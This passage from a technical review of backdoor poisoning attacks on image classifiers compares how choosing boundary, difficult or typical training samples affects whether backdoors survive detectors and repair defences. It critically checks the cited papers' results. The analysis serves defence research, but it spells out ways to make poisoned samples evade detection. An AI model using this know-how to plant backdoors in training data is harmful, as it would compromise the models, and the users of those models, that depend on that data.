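The overlap did not always protect the attacks. Detection began to improve as the number of mislabelled images approached 1,000. With a different network, VGG-16, spectral signatures found more than half of the poison from both attacks, and on a set of traffic signs it found 43% and 74%. Defences that don't rely on latent groups, such as the coreset defence, also worked better in some cases. Neural Cleanse reduced Adaptive-Patch's success rate from 97.5% to 2.2%.

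Detector designers now use Adaptive-Blend as a stress test. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) adds a harder version for CIFAR-10. The target class is "dog" and the trigger is made of pieces of a dog's face, so the trigger resembles the natural features of the target class.

Qi and colleagues chose their images at random and changed the labels and triggers. Their results show that poisoned and clean samples can overlap, but not that an attacker can make them overlap just by choosing different images.

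### Why uncertain images might blend in

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, He, Xing and colleagues (2023) claim that poisoned samples near the decision boundary are harder to detect. They started with randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and measured each image's distance from the centre of its own class in a clean model, before adding the trigger. They also measured its distance from the centre of the target class in the backdoored model, with the trigger added. Most of the images lay close to the centre of their own class, and the closer they were to it, the farther they tended to end up from the target class.

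Suppose again that the target class is "bird". A typical frog looks nothing like a bird, so the model has to represent the trigger strongly to classify the picture as one. When a blurred frog is already close to being classified as a bird, the model can represent the trigger more weakly, and the picture's representation may fall among those of real birds.

He and colleagues find such images by training a surrogate model on clean data and measuring the gap between the probabilities it assigns to the image's true class and to the target class. A frog image that gets 48% for "frog" and 40% for "bird", the target class, has a gap of 0.08 and lies near the boundary between the two. One that gets 99% for "frog" and almost nothing for "bird" has a gap near 1. The measure isn't perfect, since an image that gets 2% for "frog", 1% for "bird" and 95% for "cat" also has a tiny gap without being close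 to the frog–bird boundary.

In a dirty-label attack, an ambiguous picture of a frog relabelled "bird" already has features that fit its new label, so the model can rely less on the trigger. That should make the backdoor less conspicuous, but also weaker. Ambiguous pictures have the opposite effect in Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, where they push the model to rely on the trigger.

### What the theorem proves

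He and colleagues support the argument with a theorem about a simplified latent space. It has two dimensions and contains two classes, each spread evenly over a disc of radius r, with the target class centred on zero. The attacker takes a single sample from the other class and gives it the target label, and the trigger shifts it to a point x. To measure how far x stands out, they use the Mahalanobis distance, which compares a point's distance from a class with how widely the class itself spreads. As the number of clean samples grows, the squared distance tends to

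4‖x‖² / r²

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary distance from x to the centre of the target class. The 4 comes from the shape of the class. Points spread evenly over a disc of radius r have a variance of r²/4 in every direction, and dividing ‖x‖² by this variance gives the formula.

With r = 1, a poisoned sample at distance 1.5 scores 4 × 2.25 = 9, and one at distance 3 scores 4 × 9 = 36. Halving the distance cuts the score to a quarter, so images near the boundary stand out less. But the most extreme clean sample, on the edge of the disc, scores only 4, so a detector with a threshold between 4 and 9 would catch both poisoned samples without flagging any clean ones. The theorem shows which poisoned sample is more conspicuous, but it doesn't show that either would escape detection.

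The result also depends on the classes being round. Suppose instead that the target class has a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in the other, as in the earlier example of a class that varies mostly in its backgrounds. A sample at distance 3 along the wide direction scores 9/4 = 2.25, while one at distance 1.5 along the narrow direction scores 2.25/0.25 = 9, so the closer sample is more conspicuous. Real classes are unlikely to be round, so closeness to the target class helps a sample avoid detection only if the sample is also close in the directions where the class varies little.

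Another important simplification is that the theorem considers only one poisoned sample. A single point hardly changes the average or spread of a large class, but a hundred points that share a trigger can change both, and the spectral signatures defence is designed to detect such a shared direction. The theorem also assumes a fixed latent space in which the trigger shifts the sample by a set amount. A neural network reshapes its latent space as it learns the trigger, and could move even the ambiguous frogs away from the birds. The distances He and colleagues measured in a backdoored network are better evidence on this point than the theorem.

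### The price of staying close

A companion theorem on how well the attack works assumes a linear support vector machine, which places a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples on either side. If the poisoned sample lies between the two classes, the new boundary falls halfway between that sample and the edge of the class it came from. At test time, the trigger shifts that whole class towards the target, and the attack succeeds on the samples that cross the boundary.

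In the previous example, the less conspicuous poisoned sample installs the weaker backdoor. Here r is still 1, the centre of the source class is 4.25 from the target's centre, and the trigger moves every image 1.75 straight towards the target. A poisoned sample 3 from the target's centre puts the boundary at 3.125, and about 87% of the triggered images cross it. A poisoned sample at 1.5 puts the boundary at 2.375, and only about 42% cross it.

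There is also a limit in the other direction. If a poisoned sample is still inside its own class after the trigger shifts it, no straight line can separate it from its former neighbours. With enough clean data, the classifier treats it as an error and the attack has no effect.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In their main experiment, He and colleagues compared random selection, the forgetting-based method FUS and boundary selection on a ResNet-18. They poisoned 0.2% of the training set (100 images) and averaged the results over five runs. They used the same type of network for the surrogate, which favours the attacker. The table gives attack success rates.

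| Attack and defence | Random | FUS | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, no defence | 99.9% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| BadNets, spectral signatures | 0.5% | 4.7% | 20.2% |
| BadNets, STRIP | 0.4% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| BadNets, Neural Cleanse | 1.1% | 13.5% | 24.6% |
| BadNets, ABL | 16.8% | 17.3% | 31.3% |
| Blended, no defence | 89.7% | 93.1% | 86.5% |
| Blended, spectral signatures | 43.7% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
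| Blended, Neural Cleanse | 82.5% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| Adaptive-Patch, no defence | 97.5% | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive-Patch, spectral signatures | 93.1% | 92.9% | 93.7% |

For BadNets under spectral signatures, the surviving share rises from 0.005 with random images to 0.22 with boundary images. The boundary attack is the weaker of the two when there is no defence, so attack strength can't explain the rise. Something about the boundary images helps more of the backdoor evade the defence.

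The evasion is also limited, because spectral signatures still removed nearly four fifths of the attack's success. Boundary selection raised attack success by 19.7 percentage points when the victim used spectral signatures, but lowered it by 6.3 points when the victim used no defence. Its expected success is therefore higher only if the chance that the victim uses spectral signatures is above about 24%.

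The trade-off can be milder. When He and colleagues mixed some random images into the boundary set, the attack's success rate without a defence recovered to 98.5%, while its success rate after the spectral signatures defence fell only to 17.5%. Defenders therefore shouldn't assume that attackers will avoid boundary samples because they weaken the undefended attack.

FUS usually landed between the other two on BadNets, although it was not designed to evade detection. Attack success without a defence stayed at 99.9%, and the surviving share under spectral signatures still rose to 0.05. Images that a network keeps forgetting may often be ambiguous, which would explain a smaller version of the same effect.

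### Where selection made little difference

Boundary selection helped most where a defence had almost eliminated the random attack. It had little room to improve the Blended attack, which mostly survived all three of the following defences even with randomly chosen images. Under Neural Cleanse, the attack's success rate was 82.5% with random images and 81.7% with boundary images. Under activation clustering, the rates were 77.1% and 77.8%. Under SCAn, the boundary attack did worse, at 78.3% compared with 84.4% for the random attack.

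The same applies to the label-consistent attack, where the success rate after spectral signatures was about 87% for all three methods. But ABL left the random version of this attack with a 0.8% success rate and the boundary version with 12.1%.

The size of the gain also depended on the dataset. For BadNets against spectral signatures, success rose only from 0.6% to 6.5% on CIFAR-100, but from 1.2% to 18.4% on a traffic-sign dataset and from 6.9% to 19.3% on the full thousand-class ImageNet. When the victim trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 images chosen with a ResNet-18, success rose from 1.9% to 11.8%. The two networks agreed on 67 of the 100 images nearest the boundary, so an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's network to choose most of the same images.

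The effect was weaker when the attacker had fewer pictures to choose from. He and colleagues simulated an attacker who could access only 1% of the training data and poisoned a tenth of it. After the spectral signatures defence was applied, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with boundary selection and 0.6% with random selection. Someone who contributes a small part of a public dataset is in this position, and may have few ambiguous pictures.

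### Is closeness the reason?

Two control experiments support the idea that uncertainty about an image affects how well the backdoor survives. Images that the surrogate classified with high confidence did even worse against defences than random ones. When He and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images at 50 but allowed images farther from the boundary, the attack succeeded more often without a defence and less often with one. However, the images closest to the boundary weakened the attack both with and without a defence.

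The number of poisoned images mattered much less. With boundary selection, going from 50 images to 500 raised BadNets' success after spectral signatures from 18.7% to 24.2%, and the surviving share from 0.20 to 0.25. The share should have fallen if a small poison set were the main protection against this detector.

Closeness in latent space is harder to establish as the cause. STRIP and Neural Cleanse do not measure distances between groups of samples, yet boundary selection helped about as much against them as against spectral signatures. A weaker response to the trigger would explain all three results, as well as the drop in attack success without a defence. Predictions would be less stable under STRIP, Neural Cleanse would need a larger mask to force the target label, and the trigger would add less variance in latent space. Both explanations could hold, because a model that relies less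 on the trigger may also move the poisoned samples less, but the experiments do not separate them. He and colleagues report attack success after each defence, not how many poisoned images each detector caught.

They did rule out one simpler form of detection. Removing the 12% of training images whose pixels differed most from their class average reduced BadNets' success only from 93.6% to 90.7%. An image with unusual pixels can still have an ordinary representation in latent space, and vice versa.

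### Problems with the comparison

Some of the baseline figures warrant caution because they probably come from an earlier paper. He and colleagues report attack success for Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch with random images, both without a defence and after spectral signatures, STRIP and Neural Cleanse. All eight numbers match those Qi and colleagues had published for a smaller network, ResNet-20, with 150 mislabelled images. Independent runs on a ResNet-18 with 100 images would be unlikely to reproduce all eight to the decimal.

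Two of these comparisons mix different measures. Qi and colleagues report that STRIP found 0.7% and 21.3% of the poisoned samples, while He and colleagues present the same numbers as attack success rates after STRIP. If STRIP found only 0.7% of the Adaptive-Blend samples, the attack success rate should have barely changed, not fallen to 0.7%. The apparent gains from boundary selection in these cases, to 8.6% and 29.8%, therefore have no sound baseline. The near-tie for Adaptive-Patch under spectral signatures is also doubtful.

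The BadNets results after a defence differ between the two papers, so this problem doesn't affect the main finding. A smaller inconsistency is that the fuller results in He and colleagues' appendix give the boundary attack 23.2% after spectral signatures and 26.2% after STRIP, instead of 20.2% and 23.7%. Clean accuracy was 95.1% with boundary images but 92.5% with random ones, which He and colleagues count as another advantage of their method. The gap is puzzling because 150 random BadNets images lowered accuracy by only half a point in Qi and colleagues' tests. If the randomly poisoned models trained less well for an unrelated reason, the comparison would be less fair than it looks.

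None of these experiments involves a defender who expects boundary selection. In replies to reviewers, He and colleagues accept that such a defender could use a surrogate model to look for low-confidence samples. They argue that removing these samples would harm training, because images near the boundary are important for it. By their numbers the harm might be small, since they set their threshold to admit only 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for a given target class. Getting a suitable model is the harder problem, because one trained on the suspect data will have learned the trigger and may be confident about the poisoned images. The defender would therefore need a model trained on trusted data.

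### Moving the trigger to the boundary instead

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, also build an attack from samples near the boundary, but argue that these samples make a backdoor stronger. Few training images lie in the region between classes, so a relabelled sample there can easily move the boundary. They estimate that such a sample shifts the model's weights about ten times as much as one from the interior of a class. Five to ten of these samples were enough to give nearly the whole region the attacker's label.

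This seems to contradict He and colleagues, whose boundary images weakened the attack. The difference comes from the trigger. With BadNets, the attacker has to move an image of an ordinary truck from deep inside its class to "bird". Feng and colleagues instead optimise a faint overlay to push every image into the same thinly populated region. Once the model has learned to give that region the target label, it will give that label to any triggered image.

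Feng and colleagues' attack usually succeeded more than 90% of the time with only 0.01% of the data poisoned (five images on CIFAR-10). Beatrix and IBD-PSC typically caught less than 10% of the triggered inputs, although SCALE-UP caught more. ABL, NAD and FT-SAM all left the success rate above 85%. These effects are much larger than those He and colleagues achieved, but they came from designing the trigger. They are evidence that the region between classes is a weak point, but they don't show that choosing ambiguous images would exploit it equally well.

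The images that best evade detection may also not be the ones that let an attacker poison the fewest images. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang and colleagues chose their 20 images by taking the one closest to the centre of each group of similar images. According to He and colleagues' account, typical images like these should be the easiest to detect. The two notions of "typical" differ, though, because Yang and colleagues measured similarity with a general-purpose image model rather than in the victim's own latent space. They cite the confidence rule but leave it out of their comparison, so it remains unknown whether an attacker could evade detection this well while poisoning so few images.

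## Does higher attack success after a defence mean the defence was evaded?

In most of He and colleagues' BadNets tests, the boundary attack was weaker than the random attack without a defence but more successful after one, so greater strength can't explain its advantage. Most selection methods are harder to judge because they strengthen the attack even without a defence. That alone can raise its success after a defence, yet papers often describe the higher figure as resistance to the defence.

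Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who proposed the decoy shortcut, published enough numbers to check this in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*. Although He and colleagues list the paper's method, Learnable Poisoning sample Selection (LPS), among those that pursue strength and ignore stealth, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested it against six defences and concluded that good selection probably makes an attack more resistant to defences.

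### How LPS works

The idea behind LPS is that a trigger learned from the most difficult poisoned images should also work on easier ones. With w for the weights of a surrogate model and m for the set of images to poison, the objective is

minimise over w, the maximum over m, of L(w, m)

L is the surrogate's average loss on the dataset when the images in m are poisoned. The choice of images pushes the loss up and the training pushes it down. For a given surrogate, each image's contribution comes down to one number:

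score = loss on the triggered image with the target label − loss on the original image with its true label

LPS selects the highest-scoring samples, taking an equal number from every class except the target. In one BadNets test, dropping both of these class rules reduced attack success from 80.6% to 71.5%, still above the 68.0% for the forgetting-based method, FUS.

An image that LPS selects as "difficult" can be hard to learn as the target class but easy to recognise as its original class. Suppose that two truck pictures, once triggered and relabelled "bird", both have a loss of 3. LPS subtracts the surrogate's loss on the original picture from this. If the surrogate gives the first original a 99% chance of being a truck, its loss on that original is 0.01 and the score is 2.99. If it gives the second only 50%, the loss is 0.69 and the score is 2.31, so the more recognisable truck scores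 higher.

### What six defences left behind

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.216% of CIFAR-10, or 108 images. They used four triggers: BadNets, Blended, the clean-label SIG attack, and Trojan-WM, a watermark that the attacker optimises to excite chosen neurons. The defences were ordinary fine-tuning, fine-pruning, ABL, NAD, CLP and I-BAU. All six aim to produce a safe model, and the results don't include how many poisoned samples any of them found, so "evasion" here can only mean that the backdoor survived.

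LPS had a higher attack success rate than random choice in 22 of the 24 combinations of trigger and defence. Each surviving share below is the success rate with a defence divided by the rate without one.

| Trigger and selection | Success without a defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ABL | NAD | CLP | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, random | 69.7% | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
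| BadNets, LPS | 81.9% | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Blended, random | 53.2% | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Blended, LPS | 59.7% | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| SIG, random | 12.6% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.11 | 0.16 | 1.23 | 0.24 |
| SIG, LPS | 41.3% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 1.18 | 0.19 |
| Trojan-WM, random | 89.4% | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
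| Trojan-WM, LPS | 93.8% | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

By this measure, LPS beats random choice in 15 of the 24 cases instead of 22.

For Blended, the shares are nearly the same for both kinds of selection, averaging 0.48 for each. The defences removed about the same proportion of each attack, and LPS ended higher because it started higher. For SIG, attack success after fine-pruning was 10.8% with random images and 36.6% with LPS, but it was already 12.6% and 41.3% without the defence. Fine-pruning hardly affected either version, so the gap between them is weak evidence that LPS made the attack more resistant.

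BadNets is different because its share rose under every defence, with the largest rise under CLP, from 0.14 to 0.48. The Trojan-WM share fell from 0.52 to 0.32 under fine-pruning but rose from 0.03 to 0.63 under CLP. Both defences prune the network, but fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, while CLP removes strong amplifiers. The LPS samples may have led the model to store the trigger in the mostly inactive neurons instead of the amplifiers. The paper reports no measurements of individual neurons that would test this.

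The ABL results are weak evidence on whether the defence was evaded, because clean accuracy fell from about 94% to between 62% and 77%. Few users would accept such a model, and attack success is hard to interpret when the model misclassifies roughly a quarter or more of ordinary images. The small number of poisoned samples may explain the drop, since at least 392 of the 500 images that ABL normally isolates would have been clean. I-BAU also reduced clean accuracy, to between 76% and 89%.

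### Separating strength from survival

The gain from LPS after a defence can be split into two parts. With A for attack success without a defence and S for the surviving share, the gain is

S(random) × [A(LPS) − A(random)] + A(LPS) × [S(LPS) − S(random)]

The first part is the gain LPS would have had if the defence had removed the same proportion of both attacks. The second part comes from the difference between the proportions it actually removed. The results below are in percentage points, averaged over the six defences.

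| Trigger | Gain from LPS after a defence | Part due to strength | Part due to survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.3 | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| Blended | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| SIG | 22.8 | 22.0 | 0.8 |
| Trojan-WM | 9.6 | 1.9 | 7.6 |

Greater strength accounts for nearly all of the gain with Blended and SIG, but only about a fifth with BadNets and Trojan-WM. The rest comes from the backdoor surviving the defences better. CLP accounts for half of this survival gain with BadNets. With Trojan-WM it accounts for more than all of it, because against the other five defences the backdoor survived slightly worse, on average, with LPS samples than with random ones.

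FUS offers another check because it was no stronger than random choice overall in this experiment. Without a defence, its success rates were within seven percentage points of those for random choice with all four triggers. After a defence, FUS did better than random choice in 13 of the 24 cases, about as many as expected if selection made no difference. The clearest exception was again BadNets under CLP. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 69.0% of the time with FUS and 69.7% with random images, but after CLP the rates were 35.5% and 9.6%.

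### Why CLP is the exception

When success rates are close to 100%, an attack can have a higher surviving share just because it is stronger. In an invented example, a defence divides the odds of a successful attack by 100. An attack that succeeds 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1, which fall to about 1 to 1, or 50%. An attack that succeeds 99.9% of the time falls only to 91%. The attacks had almost the same success rate without the defence, but their surviving shares are 0.50 and 0.91. Near 100%, the success rate no longer shows how thoroughly the model has learned the trigger.

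This effect seems too small to explain the CLP results. For BadNets with random images, CLP divided the odds of a successful attack by about 22. Dividing the odds for the LPS attack by the same factor would leave a success rate of 17%, but the actual rate was 39%. For Trojan-WM, the same calculation gives 5%, but the actual rate was 59%. The calculation assumes that a defence always divides the odds by the same factor, which is only a convenient guess, but the gaps are large.

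Something other than strength therefore probably helped the backdoor against CLP. It may have been the choice of samples or CLP's cut-off. A backdoor can survive almost intact if the amplification of its channels falls just below the cut-off. The clean accuracies fit the cut-off explanation. CLP lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point for each of the random BadNets and Trojan-WM models, but by only 0.4 and 0.2 points for the LPS models, which suggests that it changed them less. A defender willing to lose a full point could have set a stricter cut-off and might have removed more of the backdoor.

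NAD and I-BAU also reduced the BadNets model's accuracy less when LPS had chosen the poisoned samples. Accuracy after NAD was 91.8% with LPS and 88.2% with random selection, and after I-BAU it was 89.0% and 84.6%. Some of the backdoor's higher survival may therefore reflect a milder repair. Fine-tuning doesn't fit this explanation, since it reduced the LPS model's accuracy more than the random model's and still left more of the backdoor in place.

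### Few runs and real risks

The defence table gives one number per case and no measure of spread, so small differences between success rates mean little. In separate tests without a defence, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues ran each attack three times. With random images, the standard deviation was between four and seven percentage points for every trigger except SIG. The averages also differ from the undefended rates in the defence table. For example, SIG with LPS averaged 32.7%, compared with 41.3% in the table, and Trojan-WM with random images averaged 80.0%, compared with 89.4%.

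Dividing by these averages instead shows which results are fragile. For Blended under fine-pruning, the share for random choice rises from 0.46 to 0.48 and the share for LPS falls from 0.47 to 0.43, which puts LPS below random choice. For SIG with LPS under NAD, the share rises from 0.71 to 0.90. The CLP results hold up, with shares of 0.15 and 0.51 for BadNets, although only repeated runs of the defence itself could show how stable they are.

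Random selection is an especially variable baseline when the attacker uses few samples. In Yang, Chen and colleagues' tests on Imagenette with 23 poisoned images, the success rate of the random BadNets attack had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points over five runs. Muhamed and colleagues' language-model results also varied widely between poison sets of the same size. Any selection method could therefore look resistant to a defence if it were compared with a single unlucky random set.

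The surviving share also doesn't measure how often the trigger still works after the defence, which matters most to someone using the model. After fine-pruning, a SIG trigger works about one time in nine if the attacker chose images at random, and more than one time in three if the attacker used LPS. The user is in more danger with LPS, whether or not the defence worked as well as before. The share is more useful to someone designing a defence, because it helps them tell whether the method has stopped working or merely faces a stronger attack.

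The BadNets results, where every share rose, and the results under CLP suggest evasion. Greater attack strength alone could explain the results for Blended, for SIG under every defence except NAD, and for FUS, which gained no general advantage when it was no stronger than random choice. Strength fits more of the table, but evasion may still explain the results for particular defences, and He and colleagues' boundary results support this. Comparing attacks of equal strength would help to separate the two explanations. With 216 random images, the undefended BadNets attack succeeded 81.7% of the time, almost exactly the rate from which LPS started, but the defence table covers only the 108-image attacks.

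### Selection methods disagree about the best samples

Even a clear result for LPS would not settle the question for other selection methods, because they choose different, sometimes opposite, kinds of images. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that the Tiny ImageNet images chosen by LPS were clear examples with distinctive patterns, and inferred that a clean model would classify them confidently. Images that LPS chose from the same class also resembled one another more than those chosen by FUS did. In a test with the Blended trigger, the model rarely forgot the LPS samples once it had learned them.

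FUS does the opposite and keeps the poisoned samples that a model forgets most often. Both methods have beaten random choice in their designers' own tests, so the best samples may depend on the set-up. Xia and colleagues measured forgetting with far more poison and added poisoned copies while keeping the originals, whereas Zhu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the originals. In their three-run tests with 108 images, FUS beat random choice by only about two percentage points for BadNets and half a point for Blended, both well within the spread between runs.

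The methods also differ on whether to choose images near the decision boundary. Wu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, introduced the RD score, which favours images far from the target class. They argue that an image near the boundary contributes little to a backdoor because the model hardly has to change to give it the new label, whereas a distant image forces a larger change. The smaller change is why He and colleagues value boundary images, since a model that changes less is harder to detect. The two groups largely agree about what these images do, but Wu, Han and colleagues wanted a strong backdoor and tested no defences, while He and colleagues wanted an inconspicuous one.

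How well the RD score selects poisoned samples also depends on when the attacker measures it. In Wu, Han and colleagues' tests, the chosen samples worked better than random ones when the score came from a model trained for about six epochs, but worse when the model had trained for more than fifteen. They suggest that by then the model has already fitted the most useful poisoned samples, which therefore get low scores.

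Two later methods favour typical images, but for different reasons. Wei and colleagues search only among the images closest to the centre of their class, because they found that poisoning images with distinctive features of the class helps the attack most. Yang, Chen and colleagues choose a typical image from each of many groups to avoid near-duplicates. LPS may waste samples on near-duplicates, since its chosen images look alike, but Yang, Chen and colleagues don't include it in their comparison.

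*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-Only Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes selecting "hard" samples for clean-label attacks. Attackers choose these samples because difficult pictures with correct labels push the model to rely on the trigger.

Published results conflict on which selected samples survive a given type of defence. Li, Sun and colleagues report that backdoors built with PFS, which favours images that the trigger changes little, survive pruning better than those built with FUS. Li, Xia and colleagues report the reverse, although the two papers share five authors. Li, Sun and colleagues also concede that PFS has no significant advantage over FUS against defences in general.

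Testing a defence against one kind of selected poison therefore gives little evidence of how it would handle the others. Zhao and Wressnegger tested their coreset defence against an attacker who picks images the model is uncertain about. LPS tends to choose clear images, which would test a different weakness because they could enter the coreset only if the trigger and the wrong label made the model uncertain about them. Boundary images and images with a high RD score may also end up in different parts of latent space, so a defence could catch one set and miss the other, even if both had the same number of images and the same trigger.

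## Do detectors catch fewer poisoned samples when hard ones are chosen?

The studies by He and colleagues and by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured how often selected attacks succeeded after a defence, but not how much of the poison a detector caught. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2025) reports how much was caught for clean-label attacks. It tests selected and random poison against fourteen defences.

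### A supplier who sees only one class

The attacker in this study supplies the images for one class and knows nothing about the other classes, the victim's network or its training. Such a supplier is plausible when a dataset has to come from many places, for example when someone photographs a plant that grows only in their region, or when each user of a face-recognition system provides their own pictures. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the images, leaves the labels correct and makes that class the target.

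An attack that poisons randomly chosen images is often weak because the model can classify most of them without the trigger. Turner and colleagues distorted their images to make the model rely more on the trigger, whereas Nguyen and colleagues looked for images that were already hard to classify, such as a photo in which a bird appears only as a blurred shape on a branch.

An attacker who has data from only one class can't train a model to tell the victim's classes apart, so they estimate difficulty in two other ways. With the neighbour rule, they use a network pretrained on general images to find and favour images that lie far from their nearest neighbours in the target class. With the surrogate rule, they train a model to separate the target class from unrelated images, and favour the images with the highest loss.

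In the main test, 10% of one CIFAR-10 class (500 images, or 1% of the dataset) was poisoned and a ResNet-18 was trained on the data. Without a defence, choosing images by the neighbour rule instead of at random raised the attack success rate from 45.0% to 91.7% for BadNets, from 37.6% to 52.9% for Blended, and from 60.5% to 80.6% for SIG. With BadNets, 250 selected images gave a success rate of 86.2%, compared with 78.3% for 1,000 random ones.

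Nguyen and colleagues poisoned 25 images with Narcissus, a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger. The attack succeeded 13% of the time with easy images, 56% with random ones and 90% with hard ones. Selection helped much less on a traffic-sign dataset, where BadNets' success rate rose from 5.8% to 10.9%.

Access to data from every class doesn't consistently help the attacker. A rule that ranks images by the loss of a model trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached 87.6% with BadNets, 58.2% with Blended and 80.8% with SIG. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this rule doesn't outperform their own method. For Blended, however, they compare it with a neighbour-rule result of 66.5%, which their main results list under twice as much poison. With the same amount of poison as the loss rule, the neighbour rule reached 52.9%.

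### Discarding half the data to catch half the poison

A detector is useful only if it flags a larger share of the poisoned images than of the clean ones. The table shows the share of poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set that each of four detectors flagged, with the share of clean images in brackets.

| Trigger and selection | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ASSET |
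|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, random | 0% (0%) | 32.8% (50%) | 35.2% (50%) | 70.8% (54%) |
| BadNets, neighbour rule | 0% (3%) | 58.0% (50%) | 40.8% (50%) | 62.4% (53%) |
| Blended, random | 0% (3%) | 75.6% (50%) | 77.2% (50%) | 33.2% (56%) |
| Blended, neighbour rule | 0% (3%) | 53.2% (50%) | 55.6% (50%) | 57.2% (54%) |
| SIG, random | 0% (0%) | 46.4% (50%) | 39.2% (50%) | 69.7% (62%) |
| SIG, neighbour rule | 0% (0%) | 50.8% (50%) | 38.0% (50%) | 32.8% (54%) |

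Spectral signatures and SPECTRE discarded about half of the clean images every time. Discarding a random half of the dataset would also catch about half of the poisoned samples, so catching 50% of them is no better than chance.

The paper gives the poisoning rate for the first three detectors as 10% of the class, or 500 images, but the results fit 250 images. The percentage of poisoned images caught is always a multiple of 0.4%, which is one image in 250. If there were 250 poisoned images, spectral signatures and SPECTRE also discarded about 25,000 images in every case, or half of the dataset. A random half of the dataset would usually contain between 44% and 56% of the 250 poisoned images.

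By this standard, spectral signatures detected the Blended attack when the poisoned samples were chosen at random, but not when the attacker used the neighbour rule. The share it caught fell from 75.6%, far above chance, to 53.2%, which is within the range of random guessing. SPECTRE's share fell from 77.2% to 55.6%. The surrogate rule had a similar effect, with spectral signatures catching 53.6% and SPECTRE 58.4%. This is the study's best evidence that selected samples can be harder to find.

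The result was reversed for BadNets, where spectral signatures caught 58.0% of the selected poison and 32.8% of the random poison. The catch rate for random poison is much worse than chance. Cleaning would have left 168 poisoned images among 25,000, raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 0.67%. Spectral signatures may have caught more of the selected poison because it flags unusual members of a class, which the neighbour rule also picks. An odd picture of a bird may get a high score even before the attacker adds a trigger.

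These tests also use spectral signatures in an extreme way, discarding 25,000 images. Under Tran and colleagues' rule, a defender who expected 250 poisoned images would remove only 375 from the target class. Discarding 25,000 shows only whether the poisoned images fall in the upper or lower half of the ranking. The method could still have ranked some selected images near the very top, or failed to rank most of the random Blended ones there.

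ASSET flagged more than half of the clean images with each of the three triggers. Selecting hard samples lowered the share of poisoned samples it caught with BadNets and SIG, and raised it with Blended. With SIG, ASSET caught 32.8% of the poisoned samples under the neighbour rule and 98.4% under the surrogate rule, while flagging 54% of the clean images in both cases. Both rules select hard samples, so hardness alone doesn't predict how many ASSET will catch.

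Activation clustering caught no poisoned samples, whether they were chosen at random or selected for difficulty. This is no evidence that selection helps samples evade detection, because the method already caught none of the random ones.

### Detectors that give each image a score

Nguyen and colleagues report the AUC of three other detectors for telling poisoned or triggered images from clean ones, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing. IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP test inputs when the model is in use, while the figures for Cognitive Distillation are for the training set.

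| Trigger and selection | IBD-PSC | SCALE-UP | Cognitive Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, random | 0.999 | 0.611 | 0.738 |
| BadNets, neighbour rule | 0.999 | 0.487 | 0.763 |
| Blended, random | 0.861 | 0.742 | 0.504 |
| Blended, neighbour rule | 0.523 | 0.612 | 0.662 |
| SIG, random | 0.788 | 0.468 | 0.954 |
| SIG, neighbour rule | 0.728 | 0.464 | 0.803 |

IBD-PSC separated BadNets inputs from clean ones almost perfectly under both kinds of selection. With Blended, its AUC fell from 0.861 to 0.523 and its F1 score from 0.331 to zero. The drop is surprising because the selected attack was stronger, which should have made triggered inputs easier to flag.

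The surrogate rule produced a Blended attack of similar strength, yet IBD-PSC's AUC against it was 0.848, almost the same as with random images. The collapse in AUC with the neighbour rule must therefore have been caused by something particular to the images that rule selected, or to the one model trained on them. Repeated training runs would distinguish between these two explanations.

In eight cases across the two tables, a detector clearly worked on random poison, meaning that its AUC was at least 0.7 or that the share of poisoned samples it caught was at least 20 percentage points above the share of clean images it flagged. The neighbour rule lowered detection in six of these cases, left one unchanged and slightly raised one. This pattern suggests evasion, though random variation could produce a similar one. If results vary a lot between models, a detector that happened to do well on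 the random poison will tend to do worse on the next set, however the attacker chose it. For the same reason, detectors that started at or below chance should tend to improve, and several did, including spectral signatures on BadNets and both ASSET and Cognitive Distillation on Blended. The paper reports one figure per case and no measure of spread.

The drop in detection of Blended samples by spectral signatures and SPECTRE is harder to dismiss because it occurred with both selection rules. However, the two detectors rely on similar traces, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests would be.

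### Many detectors had already failed

IBD-PSC detected the selected BadNets attack almost perfectly, although Nguyen and colleagues state in their conference slides that existing detection and repair defences are not effective against their attack. Cognitive Distillation's AUC rose from chance level to 0.662 when the attacker selected the Blended images, which conflicts with the paper's more modest claim that selection does not make the attack less stealthy against ASSET and Cognitive Distillation.

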